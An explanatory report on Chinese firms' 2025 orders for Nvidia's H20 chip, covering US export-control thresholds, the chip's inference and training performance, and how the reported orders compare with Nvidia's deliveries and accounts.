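# China's 2025 orders for Nvidia H20 chips: running AI models, stockpiling or training?

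## The H20 chip, the export rules and three explanations for the orders

The H20 is a data-center AI chip that the American company Nvidia designed for China, where US export controls bar it from selling its best products. In early 2025 Chinese technology companies sharply raised their H20 orders, to at least $16 billion in three months according to The Standard's *Chinese firms place US$16 billion in order for new Nvidia chips*. Three explanations have circulated since. The buyers may have needed chips at once to run the newly popular models of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer. They may have bought early because they expected Washington to ban the H20. Or some may have been gathering chips to train very large models of their own.

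These explanations imply different things about China's AI plans. If buyers used the chips right away to serve customers, that would suggest the market for AI services was growing fast. If they bought the chips because they feared a ban, the orders would be better evidence of what they expected from Washington than of what they planned to build. If they wanted the chips for a large training effort, they would be trying to match or overtake American developers at the frontier.

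Reuters' *Nvidia's H20 chip orders jump as Chinese firms adopt DeepSeek's AI models* first reported the surge on February 25, 2025, citing six unnamed people. Two of them said Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had "significantly increased" their orders since January, but none gave a quantity. The H20 was already selling well. Analysts estimated that Nvidia had shipped about one million in 2024, for more than $12 billion. heise online's *Chinese companies order more H20 chips from Nvidia for DeepSeek* says Chinese companies at first spurned Nvidia's export chips, but if those estimates are right, their reluctance cannot have lasted long.

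### Training, inference and clusters

AI chips are used for training and inference. Training uses data to compute a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. It usually takes many chips working together for weeks or months. Inference runs the trained model to produce output for customers or for the developer's own research. Engineers measure a model's input and output text in tokens, each about a short word or part of one. A training run ends once the developer has the model's parameters, but the work of inference grows with the number of tokens users request.

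A cluster is a set of chips networked closely enough to work on one job. Inference can run on a much smaller cluster than the very large ones needed for frontier training. A cybersecurity director interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect AI systems that escape human control, put the minimum for running a frontier-capable model at eight to sixteen chips, or seventy-two or more for "mixture of experts" models, which send each token through only part of the network. DeepSeek's main models are of this type. Even so, a company can serve its users from many such groups of chips spread across the country, but it cannot easily spread a single training run that way.

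### From the A100 to the H20

In August 2022 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell two data-center chips, the A100 and the forthcoming H100, to China. Nvidia warned investors that it could lose up to $400 million in sales (Fortune, 2022). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, followed with a general rule on October 7, 2022. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire describes the rule's purpose as hindering China's ability to develop or run AI models at scale.

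According to Converge Digest, the August restriction covered any future Nvidia chip that roughly matched the A100 in both peak performance and the speed of its links to other chips. A chip that fell short on either measure was exempt, so Nvidia slowed the links and legally sold the resulting chips in China as the A800 and H800.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided within a year that slower links between chips did too little to limit AI training. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) states that certain chips outside the first rule could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those it covered. BIS therefore dropped link speed as a criterion in October 2023 and based the new rule on two scores.

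BIS calculates a chip's total processing performance by multiplying the trillions of operations the chip can perform each second by the length in bits of the numbers involved. If the chip supports several number formats, BIS uses the highest result. A chip that performs 150 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 2,400. Performance density is that score divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. According to an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the area includes only logic circuits made with modern processes and excludes the memory stacks packaged beside them.

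Without the density score, a buyer could get the same computing power by combining a larger number of small chips, each under the performance limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, the press release for the new rules, describes the density threshold as a way to preempt future workarounds. The thresholds for data-center chips bound for China worked as follows.

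| Total processing performance | Performance density | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | License required, usually refused |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | License required, usually refused |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS, which may then require a license |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS, which may then require a license |
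| Below these combinations | Below these combinations | No license under these thresholds |

A chip that scores 2,300 for performance needs a license if it has 350 square millimeters of silicon, which gives it a density of about 6.6. If the same performance is spread over 800 square millimeters, the density falls to about 2.9, and the seller needs neither a license nor advance notice. A manufacturer can lower both scores by starting with a large, advanced chip and disabling much of its arithmetic hardware.

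Nvidia designed the H20 for this gap. The chip belongs to the same Hopper generation as the H100, and McGuire calls it a degraded H200, which has over six times the H20's processing power. The H20 was still the most powerful of the three chips Nvidia had developed for China, according to *Nvidia gets a boost from China's DeepSeek ahead of earnings* (Nolan, 2025).

Neither score depends on memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads its own memory, and link speed no longer counted after October 2023. Nvidia could therefore reduce the chip's arithmetic performance while keeping memory bandwidth and link speed high. BIS had written the 2023 thresholds with training in mind, but memory bandwidth matters a great deal for inference. The thresholds also applied to each chip separately and did not limit how many uncontrolled chips one buyer could acquire. A separate control, in force since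 2022, restricted the use of chips in Chinese supercomputers above a certain size, but applying it requires knowing where the chips end up.

CSET expected the 2023 rules to make Chinese companies rely, at least in the short term, on their stockpiles of earlier imports and on less advanced chips. By early 2025, the H20 was the main chip Nvidia could still legally sell them.

### DeepSeek's open models

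DeepSeek released a general-purpose language model, V3, in December 2024. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. DeepSeek reported that R1 outperformed o1, a reasoning model from the American developer OpenAI, on several benchmarks, and that its models had cost far less to develop than leading American models. Within days its app was the most downloaded in more than 120 countries, according to The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*.

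Both are open-weight models, which means DeepSeek published their parameters for anyone to download, and its terms allow commercial use. A company with enough chips could host V3 or R1 on its own machines and sell access without buying anything from DeepSeek. OpenAI did not publish the parameters of o1, so the same company could use o1 only as a remote service. Chinese businesses quickly began using DeepSeek's models. Reuters reported that Tencent had announced a test of them inside WeChat, its messaging app, and that the carmaker Great Wall had built one into its connected-vehicle system. Each company that hosted a model had to buy or rent chips to run it, so demand for chips could spread far beyond DeepSeek's data centers.

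Investors had at first feared that if DeepSeek could build a strong model cheaply, the world might need fewer Nvidia chips, and Nvidia lost around $600 billion in market value. The report of rising H20 orders a month later was evidence against that fear, and Nolan presented it to investors that way.

The main dates, most of them from Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026), are these:

- August 2022: Washington requires licenses for sales of the A100 and H100 to China.
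- October 2022: BIS issues its first general controls on advanced AI chips.
- October 2023: BIS replaces the link-speed test, and the A800 and H800 now need licenses.
- December 2024 to January 2025: DeepSeek releases V3 and R1.
- February 25, 2025: Reuters reports a surge in H20 orders.
- April 9, 2025: Washington tells Nvidia that the H20 needs a license.
- August 2025: Washington licenses some H20 sales to certain Chinese customers.
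- February 2026: Washington licenses small sales of the more powerful H200.

### Three explanations and what each predicts

Reuters' sources attributed the orders to commercial use, meaning that the buyers wanted chips to serve users now. If so, the chips should go into service soon after delivery and stay in use handling customers' requests, orders should rise and fall with the use of AI services, and ownership should be spread fairly widely. One early observation fits this explanation. A source at a large Chinese server maker told Reuters that smaller companies in health care and education were buying servers with H20s and DeepSeek's models, where previously only rich financial and telecom firms had bought AI servers. But this observation comes from a single source, in a business that gains from talk of strong demand, and it does not show how large these purchases were compared with those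 of the three giants.

Buying ahead means ordering chips before they are needed because a ban may prevent buying them later. If this drove the surge, orders should cluster around news of coming restrictions, exceed what buyers can install, and then fall even as AI use keeps growing. Reuters noted in February that the Trump administration was considering limits on the H20 and that the threat could be a factor, though its sources did not name it as the reason. US officials had long assumed that buyers would buy ahead. The Bureau of Industry and Security defended imposing the October 2022 rule quickly by arguing that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile parts for future supercomputers.

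A concentrated training effort is a program that gathers a large share of a country's or a firm's chips to train one frontier model. If the H20s were ordered for such an effort, we would expect to find them at a few very large sites, with fast networks between the chips and few owners. McGuire observes that training is easiest when all the chips are in one location. In April 2025, the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, asserted that Tencent had already installed H20s in a facility used to train a large model, as quoted in Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. If true, this would show some training on H20s at one company, but not that training was the main reason for the orders.

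All three explanations can be partly true. Stockpiling concerns when a company buys chips, while commercial use and training concern what it buys them for. A company that fears a ban may buy a year's supply in March and then use it for a chatbot, for training, or for each in turn, since the same chip can do both. Knowing who the buyers are does not show which explanation is right, because Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance all run consumer apps, rent computing power to other firms and train their own models.

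Each explanation therefore needs an estimated share. Suppose a company orders 100,000 H20s, would have ordered only 60,000 without the threat of a ban, and eventually uses 20,000 of the 100,000 for training. Buying ahead then accounts for 40 percent of the order, while training accounts for 20 percent of the use and inference for 80 percent. These figures add up to more than 100 because the first describes why the company ordered the chips and the other two describe how it used them, so a headline that picks one as "the reason" will mislead. Even a small share can matter a good deal, since a tenth of a million chips is 100,000, and an analyst would care greatly whether those were in one cluster or fifty.

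### Why intelligence analysts watch chip purchases

Governments that fear technological surprise watch for early signs of it, a practice intelligence agencies call indications and warning. In AI, the surprise they fear is a crash program, an all-out effort by a rival to reach some decisive capability first. Such a program would need many chips, and large purchases are hard to hide.

Several proposals for monitoring AI start from this point. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that governments use customs data, satellite images and power consumption to track key components for large computing sites. *Signals in the Noise*, by a specialist in satellite imagery, proposes tracking the growth of very large data centers through satellite images and announcements of chip purchases. CSET's *China's Advanced AI Research* describes a prototype "watchboard" of indicators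 for China. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States track the inputs to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide variety of tasks.

DeepSeek's releases made the case for monitoring more urgent. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argued that the signs had been visible, including glowing profiles of the company in Chinese media from 2023 onward. It called for US agencies to collect far more on foreign technology. The H20 surge came only weeks later, and an analyst who had just missed DeepSeek would have been tempted to treat it as the next warning.

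How strongly the orders suggest a crash program depends partly on what an analyst already believes about Beijing's aims, and specialists disagree about those aims. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (October 2025) calls the pursuit of AGI a top-priority project in the Communist Party's technology planning. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley's. An analyst who accepts Jamestown's view would naturally suspect a training build-up when orders jump, while on CNAS's view ordinary commercial demand is the better first guess unless evidence of where the chips went and what they ran shows otherwise.

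## Why the H20 is fast at running models and slow at training them

The H20 is much better at running models than at training them, and a few specifications explain why. Nvidia does not seem to publish them openly. In *Do we have manual/datasheet for NVIDIA H20?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a would-be buyer could find no official datasheet and was referred to the sales team. The H20 figures below come from *Together with SGLang* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a report by engineers at the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, and from Mujtaba's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*. The H100 figures come from SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM* and from *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025). TFLOPS are trillions of arithmetic operations a second.

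| | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic on 16-bit numbers (TFLOPS) | 148 | 989 |
| Arithmetic on 8-bit numbers (TFLOPS) | 296 | 1,979 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB per second) | 4.0 | 3.35 |
| Memory (GB) | 96 | 80 |
| Link to other chips in the same server (GB per second) | 900 | 900 |
| Rated power (watts) | 400 | 700 |

The H20 has about 85 percent less computing power than the H100, but Nvidia kept or improved almost everything else. Under the October 2023 rules, the H20's total processing performance is 2,368 (148 teraflops × 16 bits), just under the 2,400 threshold, while the H100's is about 15,800. Several comparisons below use the H800, which differs from the H100 mainly in its slower chip-to-chip link and is a fair substitute in most of them.

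### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A language model handles a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt. It loads each parameter from memory and applies it to all the prompt's tokens together, so it does a lot of arithmetic per load. It also stores some intermediate results for each token in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them.

In the second stage, called decode, the model produces the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every new token, the chip has to reload the parameters and the cache for the text so far, but it does very little arithmetic with each byte. Memory bandwidth therefore usually limits decode, while arithmetic speed usually limits the first stage.

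Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper*, measured how busy the main matrix multiplications kept an H100. The figure was 73 to 97 percent while the chip processed new prompts and 6.5 to 12.7 percent while it generated answers for one to eight requests at a time. Most of the arithmetic hardware that Nvidia removed from the H20 would have sat idle in the second case. In a simulation in *SPAD* (2025), a hypothetical chip with much less arithmetic capacity than the H100 generated answers at 97 percent of the H100's speed, on average.

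Companies that serve many users can use the idle hardware by batching, or handling many requests in the same step. The chip then loads the parameters once to produce a token for every request in the batch. It must still read each user's cache separately, because each user's text is different.

### The balance point

How large a batch has to be before arithmetic becomes the limit depends on the chip. Dividing its arithmetic speed by its memory bandwidth gives the number of operations it can perform in the time it takes to read one byte:

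- H20: 148 trillion operations ÷ 4.0 trillion bytes = 37 operations per byte
- H100: 989 trillion operations ÷ 3.35 trillion bytes = 295 operations per byte

*Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding* (2025) derives the same figure for the H100. Memory bandwidth limits the speed of tasks that need fewer operations per byte than the balance point, while arithmetic speed limits those that need more.

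A 16-bit parameter takes up two bytes, and applying it to one token takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition. An ordinary model therefore performs about one operation per byte of parameters for one token, 37 for 37 tokens handled together, and about 8,000 for a prompt of 8,000 tokens. The table shows the highest speed each chip could reach, ignoring the caches and all practical losses.

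| Tokens handled per load of the parameters | H20 (TFLOPS) | H100 (TFLOPS) | H20 relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.35 | 1.19 |
| 37 | 148 | 124 | 1.19 |
| 44 | 148 | 147 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 148 | 335 | 0.44 |
| 295 or more | 148 | 989 | 0.15 |

The H20 is about a fifth faster than the H100 at up to 37 tokens. The two chips are equally fast at 44 tokens, and beyond that the H100's advantage grows until it is 6.7 times as fast. Liu (2026) calculates in *Think Before You Grid-Search* that with 8-bit numbers the balance points double, to 74 for the H20 and about 590 for the H100. But each parameter then takes up half the space, so the chips are still equally fast at 44 tokens.

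### The claim that the H20 is 20 percent faster

The best-known claim about the H20's speed comes from Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), who reported in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* that it was "over 20% faster" than the H100 at running large language models. The H20's memory bandwidth is 4.0 TB/s, 19% more than the H100's 3.35 TB/s, so the claim is close to what memory bandwidth alone would predict. Nvidia had only product samples at the time, so the figure was more likely estimated from specifications than measured in customers' data centers.

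The H20 also has more memory than the H100, which is an important advantage for running DeepSeek's models. V3 and R1 each have 671 billion parameters, which take up about 671 GB at 8 bits per parameter. A server with eight H20s has 768 GB of memory, enough to hold either model with some room left for caches. A server with eight H100s has only 640 GB, so its owner needs a second server or must compress the model further. For a hospital or school that wants to run R1 for a few hundred staff, fitting the model on one server could matter more than a 20% difference in speed.

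### Long prompts and large batches

The H20's advantage disappears when prompts are long. A DeepSeek-type model has to read the whole prompt before the first word of its answer appears, and Liu estimates that reading 8,192 tokens takes about 606 trillion operations. Sixteen H20s working at half their peak speed would need at least 256 milliseconds for this, compared with about 38 for sixteen H100s.

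Providers can make up for slow reading by assigning more chips to it, but that leaves fewer for writing. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), a paper from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, calculated the best way to divide 96 H20s, in twelve groups of eight, for a service with prompts averaging 27,000 tokens and answers of 1,024. Nine of the groups had to read prompts. The paper's figures imply that a group of H200s reads such prompts about 2.6 times as fast as a group of H20s. Replacing a third of the H20s with H200s raised the number of requests the system could serve by 54 percent. These results come from a model of the system based on measured speeds, so a live service might do somewhat worse.

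Large batches also favor the H100, especially with DeepSeek's models. Their attention mechanism, which relates each token to the earlier ones, compresses the KV cache. This leaves less data to read but requires more arithmetic on each byte. Meng and Pan (2026), in *GQLA*, put the requirement at about 242 operations per byte when a single chip handles a request's attention. That is below the H100's balance point of 295 and more than six times the H20's.

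*Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025), from the Chinese developer StepFun, calculates theoretical costs from such figures, assuming rental prices of $0.80 an hour for an H20 and $2 for an H800. At those prices, reading a byte costs a third as much on the H20 as on the H800, but an operation costs 2.7 times as much. With about 8,000 tokens of text already in the cache, writing a million tokens with DeepSeek-V3 costs about $0.16 on H20s and $0.07 on H800s. The H20 is cheaper for the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an Alibaba model with more conventional attention, at $0.075 compared with $0.14 on H800s. Reuters' sources attributed the surge in H20 orders to DeepSeek's models, which are, in theory, among those that suit the chip least.

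These estimates assume that every chip runs at its theoretical peak, which none does. They also assume batches large enough to spread the time spent loading the parameters across many requests. In small batches, loading takes most of the time, even for DeepSeek's models. Liu's figures for sixteen H20s imply that arithmetic starts to take longer than loading at roughly 400 simultaneous requests, or about 25 per chip, in the layout that Ant Group and DeepSeek both use.

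### Measured speeds

Ant Group's engineers saw this limit in practice when they ran DeepSeek-R1 on H20s at scale. With 32 requests per chip, each H20 generated 675 tokens a second. Raising the number of requests by half, to 48, increased output by only 6 percent, to 714 tokens a second. Zhang and colleagues report that arithmetic speed limits the chip at large batches, and that communication between chips also saturates.

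Two other deployments, both on faster chips, allow a rough comparison with the H20. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports speeds for DeepSeek's model on 96 H100s. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) gives average figures from the live operation of DeepSeek's own service on H800s.

| Deployment | Chip | Prompt tokens read per second, per chip | Answer tokens written per second, per chip |
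|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Group, from Zhang and colleagues | H20 | 2,060 | 714 |
| DeepSeek, from *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* | H800 | 4,026 | 1,850 |
| LMSYS | H100 | 6,540 | 2,790 |

Ant Group tested prompts of 4,096 tokens and LMSYS tested prompts of 2,000, and shorter texts mean smaller caches and faster generation. They also spread the model over different numbers of chips. Even with these differences, the H20 generated between a quarter and two fifths as many tokens as the faster chips, not 20 percent more. The 20 percent figure describes small batches, while a company with millions of users wants the largest batches its customers will wait for.

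The H20 was competitive for inference at its price, even where it was slower chip for chip. At StepFun's rental rates, a million answer tokens cost about $0.31 on Ant Group's H20s and $0.30 on DeepSeek's H800s, not counting the chips that read the prompts. *MegaScale-Infer* (2025), a paper on serving mixture-of-experts models, gives the H20 a larger price advantage than those rates do, with an H800 costing 2.9 times as much and the H20 providing 3.4 times as much memory bandwidth for the same money.

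### How much training a given number of H20s can do

Training resembles reading a prompt in that the chip works on many thousands of tokens at once. Both the H20 and the H100 are therefore far above their balance points, and the H20's extra bandwidth helps little. The links between chips are not the main problem. Within a server, they are as fast as the H100's. Between servers, Ant Group's H20 machines have half as many network cards as its H800 machines, but they do arithmetic less than a sixth as fast, so they have less data to send each second.

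The total arithmetic in a training run is a simple product:

**operations = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilization × seconds**

Utilization is the share of the peak speed that goes into useful work. Chips lose time waiting for memory, for one another and for repairs, and 35 percent is a reasonable assumption for a large run. For 100,000 H20s over 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, the calculation is:

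100,000 × (148 × 10¹²) × 0.35 × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 4 × 10²⁵ operations

The total is proportional to each factor, so half the chips or half the time gives half the total. At 40 percent utilization, which StepFun's paper suggests as a practical value, the total is 4.6 × 10²⁵ operations. A developer that did most of the calculations with 8-bit numbers could nearly double that.

About 15,000 H100s would do the same work in the same 90 days. Analysts measure this in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same 16-bit arithmetic speed. The H20 chips alone would draw around 40 megawatts, compared with 10 or 11 for the H100 chips. At StepFun's prices, the run would cost about $173 million on H20s and $65 million on H800s.

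That is well short of the frontier. Blablová and Rahman wrote in July 2025 that frontier training used hundreds of thousands of chips. The largest AI data center operating at the end of 2025, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, had the equivalent of about 275,000 H200s, according to McGuire. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, so the formula gives Colossus a capacity of about 7 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, about 18 times as much as the H20 cluster. xAI may not have used all of that capacity on one model. Matching it would take about 1.8 million H20s, nearly twice as many as analysts think Nvidia shipped in all of 2024.

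The gap also widens over time. According to McGuire, the computing power used for frontier training runs has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. If that pace continued through 2026, a cluster with one-eighteenth of the leading capacity at the end of 2025 would have less than one-seventieth a year later.

A developer with more modest aims could still train a strong model on H20s. Suppose the model had 37 billion parameters active for each token, as DeepSeek-V3 does, and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, two to produce the model's output and about four to work out how the parameter should change. That makes 6 × 37 billion × 15 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. At 35 percent utilization, 10,000 H20s would finish in about eleven weeks.

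### What the type of chip tells an analyst

Knowing the type of chip helps an analyst judge what a given number could do, provided the conversion fits the use. For training, 100,000 H20s are equivalent to 15,000 H100s. For serving DeepSeek's models, they are equivalent to roughly 26,000 to 32,000 H100s, based on Ant Group's and LMSYS's results, and to almost 120,000 for small batches. Counting only H100-equivalents gives about the right training capacity but understates how many users the chips could serve.

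The H20's advantage at inference is weak evidence of what a buyer intended. Nvidia could legally sell nothing better in China in early 2025, so a company planning to train a model would have ordered the H20 too. If the H100 had also been on legal sale there, a company that chose the H20 would probably have wanted it for inference.

Huawei's Ascend 910C, a Chinese alternative to the H20, has about 750 TFLOPS on paper, five times the H20's speed. Blablová and Rahman give two reasons why many Chinese companies interested in training still did not choose it. First, Huawei made too few chips. It reportedly produced 200,000 of the earlier Ascend 910B in 2024, about a fifth of what Nvidia legally delivered to China. Second, Huawei's software was less reliable and crashed frequently, which is particularly disruptive in a training run that lasts for months.

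According to the same article, ByteDance and Tencent said they planned to use Huawei's chips for inference and keep their Nvidia chips for training, the reverse of what the H20's specifications suggest. Tencent had reportedly already trained a large model on H20s, and developers also run a lot of inference as part of training. An H20 order from either company is therefore weak evidence of commercial inference, even though the chip is well suited to it.

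## From reported orders to delivered chips

How much training or inference the H20s could do depends on how many of them Chinese companies received. The best-known figure, $16 billion, is the value of orders. Nvidia delivered less than a third of that before Washington stopped the sales in April 2025, leaving almost a million ordered chips undelivered. Chips that were delivered may also not have been installed in data centers.

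### How a purchase proceeds

A company such as ByteDance first asks how many chips it can get, when and at what price, and then places an order, often with a server maker or distributor. Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2025), for the quarter ended April 27, counts cloud providers and consumer internet companies among its "indirect customers", which buy through the firms Nvidia bills. It also warns that customers may cancel or defer orders. How freely they can do so depends on the terms. When Nvidia later offered the H200 in China, it asked for full payment in advance, according to The Daily Star's *Nvidia seeks full upfront payment for H200 chips in China*, so the buyers carried the risk that Beijing would block the imports.

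Nvidia then needs factory capacity. It has no chip factories and relies on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and other suppliers, often under contracts it cannot cancel. Some supplies have taken more than twelve months to arrive. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in July 2025 that restarting H20 supply would take nine months, according to The Standard's *Nvidia orders 300000 H20 chips from TSMC due to robust China demand*. A chip that a buyer ordered in February and wanted by May therefore had to come from stock or from production Nvidia had already started based on its own forecasts. The surge in orders could use up Nvidia's stock faster, but it could hardly increase the number of H20s that existed that spring.

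Most finished chips go to other companies, which build them into servers, typically eight to a machine. The buyer must then find space, power and networking equipment before using them. Some chips are resold first. The South China Morning Post reported that Tencent and Alibaba bought Nvidia chips from ByteDance's stockpile.

| Step | What an outsider can see | How late |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry and order | Leaks from buyers, sellers and server makers | Days to months |
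| Factory capacity | Leaks from suppliers; purchase obligations in Nvidia's accounts | Days to months |
| Delivered chip | Nvidia's revenue, seldom split by chip model | One to four months |
| Server | Server makers' accounts, if they publish any | One to several months |
| Installed chip | Company announcements, satellite images | Months, or never |

Nvidia publishes its accounts about a month after each quarter ends, so a sale on the first day of a quarter can go unreported for four months. Installation is even harder to observe. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that its dataset of large AI computing systems covers only 10 to 20 percent of existing capacity.

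Analysts therefore estimate chip purchases from financial figures. ChinaTalk's *China's Weird Chip Surplus, Explained* uses the capital spending of Chinese technology companies and Nvidia's revenue from China as proxies for the number of chips they bought. Nvidia's China revenue is only a rough guide because it includes other products and is based on where Nvidia sends the bill, which may not be where the chips go. In the quarter ended April 27, 2025, Nvidia billed $5.5 billion to customers in China and Hong Kong. H20 sales were $4.6 billion, so treating the full amount as H20 revenue would overstate those sales by about a fifth.

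### The reported orders

Qianer Liu reported in The Information that Chinese companies including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of 2025, ahead of a possible US ban. Liu cited two people with direct knowledge of the transactions. Nvidia declined to comment on the April 2 report, according to MT Newswires' *Chinese Companies Ordered $16 Billion of Nvidia Chips* (2025). Nvidia's total sales in China had been $17 billion in its previous fiscal year. Liu wrote that the orders would be a windfall only if Nvidia could deliver the chips before new restrictions arrived.

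Two later reports gave similar figures. Two people told Reuters in mid-April that orders since the start of the year had reached $18 billion, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Nvidia kept some China customers in the dark*. Nikkei Asia's sources, in an article republished by KrASIA, said ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had asked for about one million H20s, worth more than $12 billion, ideally by the end of May. That figure covers only three buyers and is probably part of the larger totals, so adding it to them would count the same orders twice. All three reports rely on a handful of unnamed sources, some of whom may be the same people.

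To turn the orders into chips, divide by the price:

$16 billion ÷ $12,000 per chip ≈ 1.33 million chips

The price is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research group estimates chip sales, assumes $10,000 to $13,000 per H20 in 2025. At those prices, $16 billion would buy 1.23 million to 1.6 million chips.

The count also depends on whether buyers ordered chips or complete servers. Epoch AI cites an estimate that a server with eight H100s costs about 38 percent more than the eight chips alone. At the same markup, $16 billion would buy servers containing only about 970,000 H20s. The markup on H20s would probably be larger, since a cheaper chip does not make the rest of the server cheaper.

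### What Nvidia sold and could not sell

Nvidia's accounts for the quarter ended April 27 provide a check on these reports without relying on anonymous sources. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s before the license requirement of April 9 and could not ship another $2.5 billion that quarter. Nvidia (2025) also told investors to expect about $8 billion less H20 revenue in the following quarter because of the new controls. The table converts each amount into millions of chips at three prices.

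| | Value ($ billion) | Chips at $10,000 | Chips at $12,000 | Chips at $13,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sold before April 9 | 4.6 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Not shipped by April 27 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Expected loss, next quarter | 8.0 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Sum | 15.1 | 1.51 | 1.26 | 1.16 |
| Orders reported by The Information | 16.0 | 1.60 | 1.33 | 1.23 |

The sum is within 6 percent of The Information's figure, so the orders were probably real and roughly as large as Liu's sources said. The close match also suggests that the sources valued the orders at Nvidia's prices, because $16 billion of complete servers would have brought Nvidia much less revenue.

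These figures match only loosely, though, because The Information counted orders from January to March, while Nvidia's quarter began on January 27. Some of the $4.6 billion must have come from orders placed in 2024. The $8 billion is a forecast that Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, based on H20 orders planned for the quarter, according to VectorShift's summary of the earnings call. It may include orders placed after March.

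The $15.1 billion also excludes anything due after July. Chinese cloud companies still expected deliveries by the end of the year, according to The Sun Malaysia, so the full order book may have been larger. Huang put the lost sales at $15 billion in Stratechery's May 2025 *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls*. Adding the $4.6 billion already sold gives almost $20 billion, which is closer to Reuters' $18 billion than to The Information's $16 billion. But Huang gave a round number in conversation, and it may include sales Nvidia hoped to make later.

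### The share that arrived

At $12,000 a chip, $4.6 billion is about 380,000 H20s. That is 29 percent of the orders The Information reported, or 26 percent of the $18 billion. The percentages are the same at any price, as long as delivered and undelivered chips cost the same.

The 29 percent is best read as a maximum, since every chip that filled an order from 2024 lowers the share of the new orders that Nvidia delivered. The true share could be slightly higher only because chips both ordered and received in the first weeks of January fall in Nvidia's previous quarter and are missing from the $4.6 billion. There were probably few of them, given how long such orders usually take. KrASIA's article is consistent with these figures, reporting that "several billion" dollars' worth of chips shipped before the cutoff.

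Deliveries did speed up. Nvidia sold the $4.6 billion in a little over ten weeks, or about $450 million a week. In 2024, it sold about $12 billion of H20s after shipments began in February, an average of about $250 million a week, although sales were probably slower at first. Nvidia had planned to ship the other $2.5 billion in the last 19 days of the quarter, roughly twice the pace of the preceding weeks. A few more weeks without a license requirement would therefore have greatly increased the number of chips in China.

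Nvidia had already made many of the undelivered chips. In July 2025, Reuters' sources put its stock of unsold H20s at 600,000 to 700,000, according to The Standard. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, also estimated the stock at several hundred thousand. Adding the 380,000 chips Nvidia had delivered gives 980,000 to 1.08 million, or about three quarters to four fifths of the 1.33 million ordered.

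### Why the charge shrank

Nvidia announced on April 15 that it expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion for H20 inventory and purchase commitments. The final charge was $4.5 billion. In Nvidia's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Kress said the charge was lower than expected because the company reused certain materials, which Fortune (2025) valued at about $1 billion.

The charge covers what Nvidia had spent on H20s it could no longer sell and what it still owed suppliers for more of them, while sales are what customers pay. The smaller charge therefore does not mean that Nvidia delivered another $1 billion of chips, and the two amounts cannot be added together to estimate the size of the order book.

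The charge is some evidence that the orders were firm. Kress tied it to orders that Nvidia had received before April 9, and a company does not usually commit billions of dollars to suppliers based on casual inquiries. Kress also said the H20 had no market outside China, so Nvidia had little hope of selling the chips elsewhere. Nvidia later found some buyers abroad, but it recorded no H20 sales to China in the quarter that ended in July, according to Fortune (2025). The total delivered to China therefore did not grow over those three months.

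### How many H20s were already in China

The estimate of one million H20s for 2024 began as a forecast. TechNode (2024) reported in July that SemiAnalysis expected Nvidia to ship over one million by December. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to make $12 billion selling AI GPUs to China* gave the price as $12,000 to $13,000 each. By February 2025, Reuters was citing the same quantity as analysts' estimate of what Nvidia had shipped, and by July 2025 as the number Nvidia had sold. SemiAnalysis may have checked its forecast against later data, but repetition alone does not make the figure more reliable.

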